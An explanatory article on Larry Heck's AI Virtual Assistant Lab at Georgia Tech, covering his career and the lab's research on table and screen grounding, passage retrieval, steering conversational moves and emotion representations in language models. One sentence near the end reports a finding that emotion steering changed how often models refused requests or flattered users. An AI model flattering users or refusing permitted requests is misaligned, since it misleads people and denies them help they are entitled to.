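# Larry Heck's AI Virtual Assistant Lab at Georgia Tech and its research on language-model assistants

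## What is the AVA Lab, and what kind of assistant does it want to build?

The AI Virtual Assistant (AVA) Lab is a research group at Georgia Tech that studies virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Larry Heck, an electrical engineer who had spent about thirty years in the speech and search industry, founded it after joining the university in 2021. The lab's long-term goal is an autonomous "digital human" that can talk freely with people, including in virtual and augmented reality, according to *Larry Heck*, a profile published by AI-CARING, a research institute he belongs to. The main obstacle, according to the profile, is a lack of precision. Language models can talk fluently about almost anything, but they make mistakes in legal and medical advice, in calculations, and in trivial matters of common sense or what the user is doing at that moment.

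Heck took his doctorate at Georgia Tech in 1991. Georgia Tech's profile of him dates the jobs that followed: the research institute SRI (1992–98), the speech company Nuance (1998–2005), Yahoo! (2005–09), Microsoft (2009–14), Google (2014–17) and Samsung (2017–21), where he was also chief executive of Viv Labs, a company that the inventors of Siri had started. Several well-known assistants came out of this stretch. Georgia Research Alliance's *Larry Heck, Ph.D*, a profile from the body that helped recruit him, credits him with founding Microsoft's Cortana and the Google research group behind Google Assistant, and with leading Samsung's Bixby in North America. (On Cortana, Heck, in *Larry P. Heck*, his own web page, says "co-founder".)

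In a spring 2024 interview with Georgia Tech's engineering magazine, Heck traced Cortana back to a section on "Conversational Search" that he wrote in 2009 for Microsoft's long-range search plan. The project that followed was called Project Louise. The name presumably comes from a story of his father's, which Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance in an undated interview after his 2021 move. His father had just gotten nowhere with an airline's voice system, and he thought Louise, the telephone operator in Gettysburg, South Dakota, in the 1930s, was better. You cranked the telephone and she answered. If your refrigerator had broken, she gave you the repairman's name, and she might add that he was usually at the diner around then, so she would try there first.

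Heck is now a professor of electrical and computer engineering and of interactive computing at Georgia Tech. He holds the Rhesa S. Farmer chair in advanced computing concepts and is a Georgia Research Alliance Eminent Scholar. *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (Yang, Stolcke and Heck, 2025), a tutorial on voice assistants, also lists him as Chief Scientist of Tech AI, the university's AI initiative, and Executive Director of its Machine Learning Center. The university's profile of him includes neither title, so they are less certain to be current than the professorship and the chair.

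### How a language model handles a request

Suppose someone asks a phone, "Is the pharmacy on Elm Street open on Sunday?" In today's assistants, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained to predict text, interprets the request and writes the reply. It splits the question into word fragments and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each fragment, called the fragment's hidden state. In later layers, the hidden state for "open" can reflect that the question is about a shop's hours, not a door.

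A subspace is a small set of directions in a model's hidden states or weights (the numbers learned in training) that carries one kind of information. One subspace might carry the worry in the caller's wording. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes. A developer might use it to make the assistant ask "Which pharmacy do you mean?" before answering.

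None of this supplies the actual Sunday hours, and without a source the model may produce a plausible time. Grounding means tying the answer or action to something outside the model, here perhaps the pharmacy's web page. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches passages that look relevant and the model then answers from them. This can fail if the search fetches the wrong page or the model misreads what was fetched.

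Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, for example on thousands of pharmacy calls. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small added matrices. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a model lasting habits of conversation than facts that change, such as opening hours.

### The programme of 2021

Heck set out his approach in a talk to students on 29 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. His abstract, in Georgia Tech's *ECE Student Seminar* (2021), presents the approach in three parts. He had been developing them for a decade, so the lab could build on much of his industrial research from the start.

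He called the first part the Conversational Web. Search engines have enormous logs of what people typed and which results they clicked, and each click is a rough clue to what the words meant. Heck wanted to use these logs to train dialogue systems, and to ground conversations in the web page or app screen in front of the user.

In Master-Apprentice Learning, the assistant is an apprentice that learns from its human master through conversation and on-the-spot demonstrations. In the early Georgia Research Alliance interview, Heck gives the example of a user who asks for "back-row seats" to a show. An assistant that doesn't recognize the phrase would normally abandon the request. Here the user opens the theatre's seating plan and shows the assistant what the phrase means, and the assistant remembers it.

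Machines-Teaching-Machines would then let assistants learn from one another. The idea was inspired by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that got better at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Heck proposed treating a conversation with a goal as a similar but cooperative game. He thought the three parts together could make assistants' collective knowledge grow exponentially.

The analogy with Go is loose. A program can tell exactly who won a game of Go, and it can check whether a ticket was booked, but it is much harder to score automatically whether the customer wanted that ticket or felt understood. Errors could also spread the same way useful lessons do. If one user teaches an assistant the wrong meaning of "back-row seats", every assistant that learns from it learns the mistake too.

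### What the lab wants now

The Georgia Research Alliance interviewed Heck again as he marked his fifth year as an Eminent Scholar, so the interview dates from about 2026. His stated goal is an avatar that can hold a full conversation and interpret a person's words together with their tone of voice, facial expression and hand gestures. In the earlier interview he described a similar assistant, "Ava", which would sit in on a lab meeting, visible through augmented-reality glasses, and transcribe, summarise and join in.

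In the earlier interview, he expected such scenes to begin appearing "in just a few years". In the later one, he says he has learned how hard the problem is, and he plans to spend the next three to five years building the foundation, which he calls a "conversational operating system". He attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of good recordings of face-to-face conversation, and his team is starting to collect and annotate its own. The lab has also looked inside language models for the subspaces that carry emotion and conversational moves (what a turn does, such as asking or acknowledging), so that it can control them.

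The lab had already tried to address the data problem for gesture. In *Allo-AVA*, Punjwani and Heck (2024) assembled about 1,250 hours of online video, mostly talks, interviews and panel discussions. Software located the speakers' joints and facial features and matched their positions to the words of the transcript. The pair then trained a basic model on this data to produce gestures. Fifty people rated its gestures 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.2 for an earlier system, Speech2Gesture.

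A companion paper, *Large Body Language Models* (Punjwani and Heck, 2024), describes a fuller version. One network combines text, audio and video, and a second turns random noise, step by step, into a sequence of body poses that fits them. Further stages smooth the movement. The system scored 1.12 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real gestures, where lower is better, while the best earlier system in the comparison scored 1.52. That is a reduction of about 26%, somewhat less than the 30% stated in the paper's abstract.

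I̶t is best to treat this as an early step.

Half of the videos are TED talks or formal presentations, with one person addressing an audience, so they show little of how a listener nods or frowns while someone else is speaking. Most of the speakers are Western and most of the speech is English. It is also unclear what an avatar should learn from the pace of speech, because Punjwani and Heck report a strong correlation between speech rate and hand movement in one analysis (0.72) and almost none between speech rate and overall movement in another (0.03). They list real-time speed as a possible weakness, which matters because an avatar that gestures late would not be much use in conversation. In the companion paper, they call for proper user studies.

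### Speed, privacy and the first uses

Delay matters for speech as much as for gesture. Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance that assistants today usually send a user's question to a data centre and wait for the answer, which slows the conversation. He proposes running more of the computing on the user's own device, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He expects this to save companies money and improve privacy. The lab is also pruning large models into smaller ones and combining several of these, so they can run on more kinds of devices.

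A model on a phone still has to answer quickly, so the lab has explored speculative decoding. A language model normally writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. In speculative decoding, a process that needs less computation guesses several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeps them up to the first one it rejects, and continues from there. This produces several tokens in about the time of one if the guesses are good, but wastes the effort of guessing if they are poor. With the standard checking rule, the method affects the speed of the answer but not its quality.

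A pruned model, however, may well know less and make more mistakes, and imprecision was the weakness the lab set out to fix. Grounding could make up for some of this, since a model that reads the pharmacy's hours on a web page doesn't need to have memorised them. But if the model has to fetch the page over the network, some of the delay returns, and some of what the user asked is exposed again.

Heck says the lab is looking closely at two uses, tutoring and helping people do AI research. Both ideas go back at least to the spring 2024 interview with Georgia Tech. In it, he imagined students checking out a personal AVA when they arrived on campus, which would help them plan their courses, tutor them through difficult ones and stay with them until they left. Researchers would have theirs read large numbers of articles, then brainstorm with it about what to try next. Both are demanding uses to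 start with, since a student who needs a tutor, for example, will often have trouble noticing when the tutor is wrong.

### Heck on trust

Heck said in the 2024 interview that an assistant should extend a person, not replace one. In both conversations with the Georgia Research Alliance, he compared such an assistant to Iron Man's suit, which makes the wearer superhuman. In the earlier conversation he added that the suit "can't do anything by itself". In the later one he stressed that the wearer falls out of the sky if the interface is slow or clumsy.

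The suit comparison doesn't quite fit the lab's stated goal of an *autonomous* digital human. Perhaps "autonomous" means only that the avatar can converse without a script, in which case there is no conflict. But an Ava that participates fully in a meeting is already more like a colleague than a suit, and people may check a colleague's work less closely than a tool's.

Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance in the earlier interview that no risk-free technology gives you everything you want. He said consumers need to be in control of their privacy, and companies have to make that control easier to use so that trust can build. He raised privacy himself in connection with the master and apprentice, because what one user teaches an assistant is most useful when other people's assistants learn it too. Running models on the device can keep a conversation there, but sharing what the assistant learned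 still means sending some information elsewhere, and someone has to decide what information to send.

### Beyond the papers

The lab has built some of this. By spring 2024, a version of AVA was running on a large screen in the lab's open space, and members were meant to talk to it whenever they walked past. The lab also contributes to AI-CARING, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation to develop AI for older adults and their carers. AI-CARING's profile *John Taylor* describes a research engineer in Heck's lab who has been developing a conversational agent platform there, powered mainly by LLMs, for ageing adults and their carers, and especially for people with mild cognitive impairment.

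Other researchers connected with the institute have asked what such users want from an assistant's explanations. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, a study for the April 2026 CHI conference, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) showed 23 older adults storyboards of a fictional home robot. Heck is not an author. The participants wanted short, direct explanations in an emergency and tended to distrust a bare confidence score such as "92% confident". They were reacting to drawings, not to an assistant that could get things wrong. Georgia Tech (2026) described it as a study of people who live alone, but the participants were eleven couples and one individual.

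## How does the lab tie an assistant's answers and actions to tables, documents and screens?

A language model that answers from memory sometimes makes up the answer. One of the lab's test conversations was about a football stadium in the Faroe Islands. When the user asked, "Which team plays there?", GPT-3.5, which had no source to consult, answered B68 Toftir. The correct answer, EB/Streymur, was in a Wikipedia table.

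The lab's usual remedy is grounding, which it has tried with tables, documents and screens. The survey *Multimodal Conversational AI* (Sundar and Heck, 2022) describes the wider task of building a system that answers questions, carries out tasks and converses like a person, using several channels such as sight and touch as well as words. Tables and screens are a small part of that task, but mistakes there are fairly easy to count.

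### Answering from a table

Sundar and Heck (2023), in *cTBLS*, built a system that works in three steps. The first finds the right table. One network turns the user's question into a list of 768 numbers, and a second network does the same for each table's title and surrounding text. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and picks the table with the highest total. If q is the question, t the right table and tᵢ the wrong ones, training adjusts both networks to reduce

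−log [ e^(q·t) / (e^(q·t) + Σ e^(q·tᵢ)) ]

which gets smaller as the right table's score pulls ahead of the others. Developers can add new tables later without retraining anything.

Sundar and Heck tested their search on HybriDialogue, a set of 4,800 conversations about Wikipedia tables and text. It ranked the right table first 77.7% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the keyword search in the previous best system. This is the 125% relative gain reported in the abstract.

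The second step ranks the table's cells. The network takes in the whole conversation, since a question like "Which team plays there?" can't be understood without the earlier turns. It ranked the right cell first for 56% of follow-up questions and in the top three for 78%. In the third step, GPT-3.5 receives the top cells and writes the reply. When given only one cell in the stadium example, it named another wrong club; the answer was in the third cell.

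Crowd workers found the three-cell version more coherent than the earlier system 84% of the time and more fluent 83% of the time. They also judged whether each reply matched the reference answer in meaning. Half of the new system's replies did, against 12.4% for the old one. That is a fourfold improvement, but a good part of it comes from swapping an older model, DialoGPT, for GPT-3.5, which scored 30.6% with no table at all. (The abstract also reports a doubling on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. The scores in the paper, 0.438 and 0.642 on the single-word version, make it about one and a half times.)

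The 50% figure also comes from a lenient test. All the versions compared started with the correct table, so search errors didn't count. The workers accepted replies that contained the reference answer plus extra material, so a reply could pass even if it ended with an invented detail.

The system can find the right table cells and still give the wrong answer. One user asked how many oil and gas companies were on a 2002 list of the largest public companies. The system found all three, but GPT-3.5 replied that there were ten publicly traded companies. A current model would probably count three rows correctly, but Sundar and Heck found that their system generally had trouble with comparisons and arithmetic.

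### Editing a table

People also want to change tables, and a model that tries can break the table itself. In the first version of the lab's next project, *iTBLS*, Sundar, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked language models to add a row or column by writing out the result. The smallest model, with no extra training, produced a malformed table 88% of the time.

*iTBLS* (Sundar, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), the version published a year later, has about 4,000 tables from scientific preprints and three kinds of request. Interpretation means answering a question about a cell, modification means swapping two cells, and generation means adding a row or column from a description. The user doesn't say which kind of request they are making, so the system also has to identify it.

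The method turns each request into a question with a short answer, then leaves the table itself to ordinary code. Suppose a pharmacy chain keeps this table:

| Branch | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | 9–5 | closed |
| Oak Street | 9–1 | 10–2 |

A manager types, "Swap the Sunday hours of the two branches." The system classifies this as a modification and prompts the model with the question "To which cells is the user referring?" The model returns the positions of the Sunday cells in the first and second rows. Code turns that answer into a command for pandas, a common Python library for tables, and runs it. Elm Street is now open 10–2 on Sunday, and Oak Street is closed. The Saturday hours can't have changed, because the model never rewrote them.

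The system adds a row in a similar way. If the manager describes a new Pine Street branch, the system uses the column headings to form one question per empty cell, such as "What is the Pine Street value for Saturday?", and finds the answers in the manager's sentence.

Sundar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, using LoRA, and compared this method with having the model write the output directly. Accuracy, measured by exact match, rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on modification requests and from 48.9% to 73.3% on generation requests. It rose only from 88.3% to 91.0% on interpretation requests, which makes sense because those were already questions.

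They also tested the method on turning paragraphs into tables and report gains of "up to 13%" in exact matches. That figure comes from one of three datasets. On the other two, exact matches fell by 0.3 and 3 percentage points, although a looser measure of similar meaning rose on all three. Some of the fall may not reflect worse tables, since exact matching penalises synonyms and the reference tables contain mistakes.

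I think the more serious limit is that valid and correct are different things.

A pandas command always yields a tidy table, even when the model has picked the wrong cells. In one published error, the model was asked to swap the second cell of row 1 with the third cell of row 2. It instead swapped the third cell of row 1 with the second cell of row 2, and nothing in the resulting table looks broken. The test also leaves out the most common edit, typing a new value into a cell.

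An assistant could guard against such slips by checking with the user first. However, *A Teacher-Student Approach to Creating Verified Synthetic Clarification and Correction Dialogues* (Poelitz and McKenna, 2026) found that even larger models struggle to ask clarifying questions about tables and to use the corrections they receive.

### Finding the right document

The first difficulty with documents is finding the relevant passage, which software has to do before the model reads anything. Dense passage retrieval (DPR), which inspired the table search in cTBLS, fine-tunes a language model to give a question and a relevant passage similar lists of numbers. Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, studied what this training changes inside BERT, an older and fairly small language model.

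They first probed BERT by training a simple classifier on its hidden states to pick the relevant passage from a few near misses, which usually differed from it by only a fact or two. Using the last layer and two passages, the classifier was right 84% of the time with ordinary BERT and 82% with the DPR-trained version. With five passages, the figures were 61% and 56%. So DPR training hadn't made BERT any better at telling the passages apart.

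To study activations, Reichman and Heck estimated each neuron's contribution by raising its weight from zero to its full value and adding up the effect on the output. They then counted the neurons with at least a tenth of the largest contribution. For a question about when manatees went on the endangered list, DPR training raised the count from 42 to 1,522. They interpret this as the model having more ways to access the same information, so that it can be retrieved with differently worded questions. The search results also became more focused. For "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", the top article was "Millennium Earl" with ordinary BERT and "Saruman" with the DPR-trained version.

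In the last experiment, Reichman and Heck took 284 questions that both versions had matched to the right passage and had GPT-4 write a false version of each fact. They then used three model-editing methods to overwrite the true facts in ordinary BERT, counting a fact as removed if the classifier could no longer pick the right passage. After DPR training, 81%, 87% or 100% of the removed facts were still missing, depending on the editing method. They conclude that DPR training rearranges knowledge without adding any, so a retriever is limited by the knowledge already in its underlying model.

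This is plausible for BERT, but the experiment doesn't establish it as a general rule. An edit that makes the classifier fail may have damaged BERT's handling of the whole topic, and Reichman and Heck suspect that related knowledge is lost too. They don't report a comparison with facts they had left alone, which would have helped, or say how many of the 284 facts each method removed. With two of the methods, 13% and 19% of the removed facts came back. They studied only the original DPR recipe with one model, though they expect the findings to carry over to DPR's successors.

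A retriever can find the page that lists a pharmacy's Sunday hours without having learned those hours, because it only has to match the question to a page about that pharmacy. Missing knowledge should hurt retrieval more when a single fact separates several similar passages, or when a name is so obscure that the model barely encodes it. Reichman and Heck mention earlier work on the second problem, known as "token amnesia".

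Keyword search is a sensible backup for obscure names because it matches the words themselves. Before the lab's experiment, *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) found that dense and keyword search return largely different passages, and that combining them consistently beat keyword search alone. The model can still misread a correct passage, as GPT-3.5 did with the oil companies and as the lab later found with emotional wording.

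### Filling in forms and finding buttons

Before iTBLS, Heck, Heck and Sundar had already turned a task into questions in *mForms*, which dates from 2020 and appeared at a conference in 2024. Their system fills in forms by translating each text field, button or icon on a screen into a question. A box labelled "From" on an airline's page might become "What city is the user leaving from?" A question-answering model then searches the user's request for the answer. If the user has said "I need to get from Boston to Denver on Friday", the model picks out "Boston" and the system fills in the box.

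Because the model has already learned to answer general questions, it can try to fill in a form it has never seen. After further training on about a tenth of the usual data, it scored an F1 of 0.97 out of 1 on ATIS, a standard set of air-travel requests. F1 penalises both wrong and missed values. The conclusion lists crowded screens, where several elements could match the same words, as a problem for future work.

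To fill in a form on a real screen, an assistant also has to find the right spot. *Hidden Forms* (Sundar, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests this with hFORMS, a dataset that pairs screenshots with written descriptions or commands. It deliberately covers the element each one refers to, so the model has to work out the element's location from the rest of the screen. A cover in a contrasting colour makes the task almost multiple choice, a plain white box is harder, and a cover that blends into the background is hardest.

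They fine-tuned two open-weight models small enough for a single graphics processor. The better one, Qwen2.5-VL, placed the centre of its guess inside the right element 86% of the time with contrasting covers on one set of phone screens, and 57% with blended ones. Sundar and colleagues then tried it on a separate collection of phone, desktop and web screens, all with blended covers. These are its scores before training and after training on the more useful of the two phone datasets:

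| Screen | Overlap with the right box, before → after | Centre inside the right box, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 6.0% → 31.4% | 26.1% → 53.0% |
| Desktop | 2.4% → 12.2% | 11.9% → 21.6% |
| Web | 3.9% → 28.8% | 20.4% → 42.4% |

The paper highlights a more than fivefold improvement on desktop and web screens, but that improvement is in overlap, which started near zero. The scores in the right-hand column, which matter more for an assistant that has to click something, roughly doubled. On desktop screens, the trained model would still miss almost four times in five. The other model, Llama 3.2, never scored above 6% in that column on desktop or web screens.

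A working assistant can normally see the button it is looking for, so these scores don't measure its error rate. A person would presumably miss some of the hidden buttons too. But real tasks take many steps, a difficulty that hFORMS leaves out. In *Grounding Open-Domain Instructions to Automate Web Support Tasks* (2021), Heck and colleagues outside the lab built RUSS, a system that follows instructions from help websites. It chose the right action for 76.7% of single instructions. Their 80 customer-service problems averaged about nine instructions each, so if errors were independent, RUSS would complete a typical problem without a mistake only about 9% of the time.

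*FormFactory* (2025) tested models on completing whole forms. The models, none of them trained for the task, clicked correctly less than 10% of the time and completed under 2% of the forms. They are from the first half of 2025, and figures like these go out of date quickly.

### Learning from written corrections

Some mistakes break common sense and can't be checked against a table or page. In *Syndicom*, Richardson, Sundar and Heck (2023) address these with a set of short dialogues built from a knowledge graph, a database of linked everyday facts. Each dialogue has sensible and faulty replies, with written feedback on each faulty one. If someone mentions having just come in soaked, a faulty reply might be "Glad it's dry out", with the feedback that a soaked person has probably been in the rain.

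Training then has two stages. One model learns to write feedback on a faulty reply, and another learns to write a better reply from the dialogue, the faulty reply and the predicted feedback. This avoids reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score.

Syndicom beat the ChatGPT of the time by 53% on ROUGE, but human judges preferred it only 57% of the time. The gap isn't surprising, since a model trained on these dialogues will pick up their wording, which raises its ROUGE score. Syndicom's procedure starts from a reply already known to be faulty, so an assistant would need another way to detect its mistakes. In 2026 the lab returned to written explanations with FLEx, which uses only a few of them. That would suit an assistant in daily use, whose owner is unlikely to write hundreds of corrections.

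## Can a model choose the right conversational move and read emotional text correctly?

An assistant, like a person, can have the right facts and still handle a conversation badly. In MapTask, a collection of recorded conversations, one person describes a route and another draws it on a slightly different map. In one recording, the person describing the route says, "Walk north until you reach the Roman baths." The person drawing says "Uh-huh", hears the next instruction, and only then says, "Roman baths? I don't have any Roman baths." Asking about the baths one turn earlier would have revealed the difference between the maps sooner.

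Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, use this exchange to discuss the limits of their system, which controls five conversational moves in a speech model. "Uh-huh" is an acknowledgement, which shows only that the listener has heard. A check confirms something already said ("the baths at the top?"), a query asks for new information, an explanation offers information that nobody asked for, and a reply answers a question.

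### Choosing a move, then wording it

Before LLMs, dialogue systems often had a dialogue manager that estimated the state of the conversation and chose the next action, and a separate generator that put that action into words. Developers could inspect each choice, but the actions often suited only one task, such as booking a flight. An LLM generates its response directly from the conversation, so there is no separate choice to inspect.

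LATENT-IM tries to recover that choice from the model's hidden states without changing the model's weights. For each turn, it averages the hidden states at one layer. A small controller network combines this average with a running summary of earlier turns and assigns a probability to each of the five moves. The controller has about half a million parameters, compared with billions in the speech model.

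The system then steers the model towards the chosen move. To find the directions, Avsian and colleagues measured how the hidden state changed as each human response in the training conversations began. For each move, they looked for the direction that best separated its changes from those of the other four. While the model writes, the system adds this direction to the hidden state at every word fragment:

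h ← h + α · c · v

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the move's direction scaled to length 1, c is the typical size of a hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, the push is a fifth the size of a typical hidden state. In the Roman baths conversation, the query direction might turn "Uh-huh" into "Which baths?" Too strong a push can reduce the share of responses that make the intended move. In one MapTask test, doubling the strength cut that share from 64% to 55%.

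### How often it makes the move a person made

Avsian and colleagues tested three speech models on MapTask and two similar collections, FindTask and CReST. In FindTask, a helper looks for objects in a kitchen, and in CReST, a searcher follows instructions through a building. The model always plays the person taking instructions. The steering directions came from MapTask alone.

The controller picked the same move as the person 60% of the time on average. Always guessing the most common move scores 42%. GPT-4o also scored 42% when it was given a few examples, but it had not been trained on these conversations. A trained classifier that used only the model's basic word representations, before any layer had processed them, reached 57%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the task, and the deeper hidden states add a few points.

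In the second test, each method received the correct move and only had to put it into words. Steering succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the best alternative, which writes ten candidate responses and keeps one that fits the move.

The full system has to choose the move and word it. These are its scores, averaged over the three speech models, with the score for always making the commonest move alongside:

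| Collection | Commonest move | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | LATENT-IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTask | 47% | 33.5% | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| FindTask | 41% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| CReST | 37% | 42.1% | 55.5% | 52.6% |
| Average | 42% | 34.4% | 46.6% | 46.9% |

On average, LATENT-IM matches fine-tuning and beats the unsteered models by 12.5 points. But fine-tuning does better on two of the three collections. The averages match only because of FindTask, which has just 156 test turns and on which one fine-tuned model scored unusually low (25%). On MapTask, the largest collection, LATENT-IM does worse than a system that acknowledges everything.

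The fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage because they trained on at most 1,000 text-only examples, although MapTask alone has nearly 9,000 training turns. More training might well have put them ahead. The stronger case for LATENT-IM is that a developer can see which move it has chosen and change the rule for choosing without retraining the speech model.

### Knowing when to stop

A separate direction, for the turn boundary, controls how long the model's response is. Avsian and colleagues computed it as the difference between the average hidden state of turns after which the speaker gave way and that of turns after which the speaker continued. Adding this direction makes the model stop sooner, and subtracting it makes the model continue. Across 250 test contexts, the average response was 24.9 words without steering, 10.4 with the strongest steering towards stopping and 71.3 with the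 strongest steering towards continuing.

Even ten words is long for an acknowledgement, query or reply, since the human ones had a median length of two or three. Shortening can also spoil moves that need more words. When the system shortened explanations, the share that still counted as explanations fell from 76% to 28%, so LATENT-IM leaves explanations and checks at their usual length.

The same direction can predict from the content of a turn whether the speaker is about to finish. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector based on pauses scored 0.932, but it has to wait for the silence. An assistant that could anticipate the end of a turn could answer sooner.

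### Which move is the right one?

Steering works much better for some moves than others. The query direction produced a query 99% of the time in one test, while the reply direction produced a reply only 14% of the time. The reply direction's effect overlaps with acknowledging, which makes sense because "yeah" and "okay" can be either replies or acknowledgments. So when the controller picks a reply, the system doesn't apply a move direction and relies on the model's own tendency to answer questions.

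People also make different moves in the same situation. After "do you see what I mean", one MapTask follower said "yeah" and another asked, "so do I go up straight first?" Where people mostly agreed, the controller matched their move 61% of the time, while always choosing the most common move for that situation would have matched it 68% of the time. Where they disagreed, the figures were 46% and 49%.

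Avsian and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from the followers' free choice. As further evidence, they report that accuracy stayed at about 52% when they gave the system the follower's map. But the model may have failed to use the map. Whether to ask about the Roman baths depends on whether the baths are on it, so the map should help at least sometimes.

The scores come from an imperfect judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B. On 500 generated responses, its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators 73.9% of the time. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, at 0.682 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The judge's instructions give "I don't have that" as an example of an explanation, but the turn about the missing Roman baths is labeled "query".

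The human and automatic rankings of the methods were almost the same, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the exact percentages. However, Avsian and colleagues also used this judge to choose the steering layers and strengths, which may have partly fitted the system to the judge's scoring tendencies. The best rival method had a similar advantage because it used the judge to pick among its candidates.

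The more basic problem is that the system learns to copy people. A perfect copy of the MapTask follower would say "Uh-huh" when the Roman baths come up. Avsian and colleagues propose a future controller that chooses moves based on how much they help complete the task. Researchers could reasonably test it on MapTask, where they could compare the drawn route with the intended one.

### Sarcasm in retrieved pages

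The lab's work on emotional text began with the passages an assistant retrieves, though a user's tone should also affect the choice of move. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) pointed out that tests of retrieval-augmented generation mostly use neutral passages like those in Wikipedia, while the open web is full of anger and jokes. They had language models rewrite retrieved passages in 11 tones, including fear, envy and sarcasm. Some of the sarcastic passages kept their facts, and others contained deliberate errors.

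Three proposed ways to help a model read sarcastic passages are to tell it to consider the writer's intent, tag the sarcastic passages, or rewrite them neutrally. *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) tested neutral rewriting on top of the other two. When every passage was sarcastic but accurate, neutral rewriting raised the share of correct answers by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from two Llama 2 models; the larger Qwen2 model gained only 0.2 points.

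When some sarcastic passages contained false facts, the average changed by less than half a point. This is expected, because a sarcastic falsehood is still false when rewritten neutrally. It may even be harder to spot without the sarcasm, which was a clue that the writer didn't mean it literally.

### Finding emotion inside the model

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also used the rewritten passages to look for an emotion subspace. Because the passages contain the same sentences in many emotional versions, emotion should be the main thing that varies across them. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence, subtracted the overall average, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the results vary most.

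The first direction ran roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, a scale psychologists call valence. The second resembled a sense of control, the third a tendency to approach or avoid, and the fourth arousal, meaning how worked up someone is. These labels are interpretations, and most directions mixed several signals.

Reichman and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for text written by people, using eight collections in English and five other languages, including tweets, children's texts and old German plays. They compared each emotion's average position in these collections with its position in the synthetic text. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, averaged between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the model and language group. Yet a simple classifier using the subspace identified a text's emotion correctly only 39% to 47% of the time.

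These results are compatible because averaging hundreds of angry sentences cancels out much of what makes each one different. The average can point in a very stable direction while single sentences remain hard to tell apart. The second figure is more relevant because an assistant responds to one message at a time. It is above chance but too low to rely on when deciding whether a user is angry or afraid.

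Reichman and colleagues then trained a small network for each emotion to shift the hidden states within the subspace. Each network had to make the model name the target emotion when asked, while keeping the final hidden state close to the original. On English text, Llama 3.1 named the target emotion 9% of the time before steering and 83% after. The rate after steering was 99% for sadness but only 58% for anger.

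This measures control over the model's reading, not its accuracy. The target emotion is usually one the text doesn't express, so a successful shift often makes that reading wrong.

Steering can also change a text's meaning. In one published example, someone writes that they didn't feel impatient while waiting in a long queue. The version steered towards anger includes the phrase "still trying to contain my frustration". Reichman and colleagues recommend using the method only openly and at the user's direction, for example to adjust the tone of a draft.

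### Do other models show the same pattern?

Later studies mostly support the valence direction. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) took an Anthropic study of 171 emotions in Claude and repeated it on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The study tested an idea similar to the Georgia Tech paper's but wasn't a replication of that paper. Gemma's main direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

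Much of the pattern was already present in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers a model looks up before its first layer runs. A model's apparent sense of a passage's mood may therefore come partly from the ordinary meanings of words like "furious".

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, then found the same broad pattern in six Gemma 2 models. Hollowell notes that the lab's results also show instruction training largely preserving the order of the emotions, though the lab studied fewer emotions and ran no significance test.

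There is less agreement on the shape of the space. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a V shape in three models, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. The bend was modest, so methods that assume straight directions still work fairly well. However, the variation was spread over many dimensions, which fits poorly with the lab's description of a low-dimensional space. Part of this may be due to the data, because Choi and Weber used ordinary Reddit comments, which vary in much more than emotion.

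Forcing a neater shape onto the space doesn't seem to help. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) tested the circular layout from some psychological theories and found that it made emotions harder to tell apart. Steering emotion also carries a practical risk. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports another group's finding that moving Llama and Qwen models along valence and arousal also changed how often they refused requests or flattered the user.

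### Does an angry passage lead to worse answers?

*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURA-QA, a dataset for testing whether models read emotional text correctly. Its 14,400 questions are about passages from old books, divided equally among nine tones. The questions are neutral, such as why a horse without shoes couldn't chase an animal across stony ground. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of questions correctly on neutral passages and 31% on angry ones, with the other tones between 34% and 39%. Training on the dataset raised the neutral and angry scores to 58% and 42%, so the gap between them barely changed.

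It is unclear how much of the gap comes from emotion, because the neutral passages are also longer (177 words on average, compared with 44 to 77 for the others) and have different questions. When people tried a sample, their answers matched the expected one 47% of the time for neutral passages and 37% for angry ones, which suggests that the angry set was simply harder.

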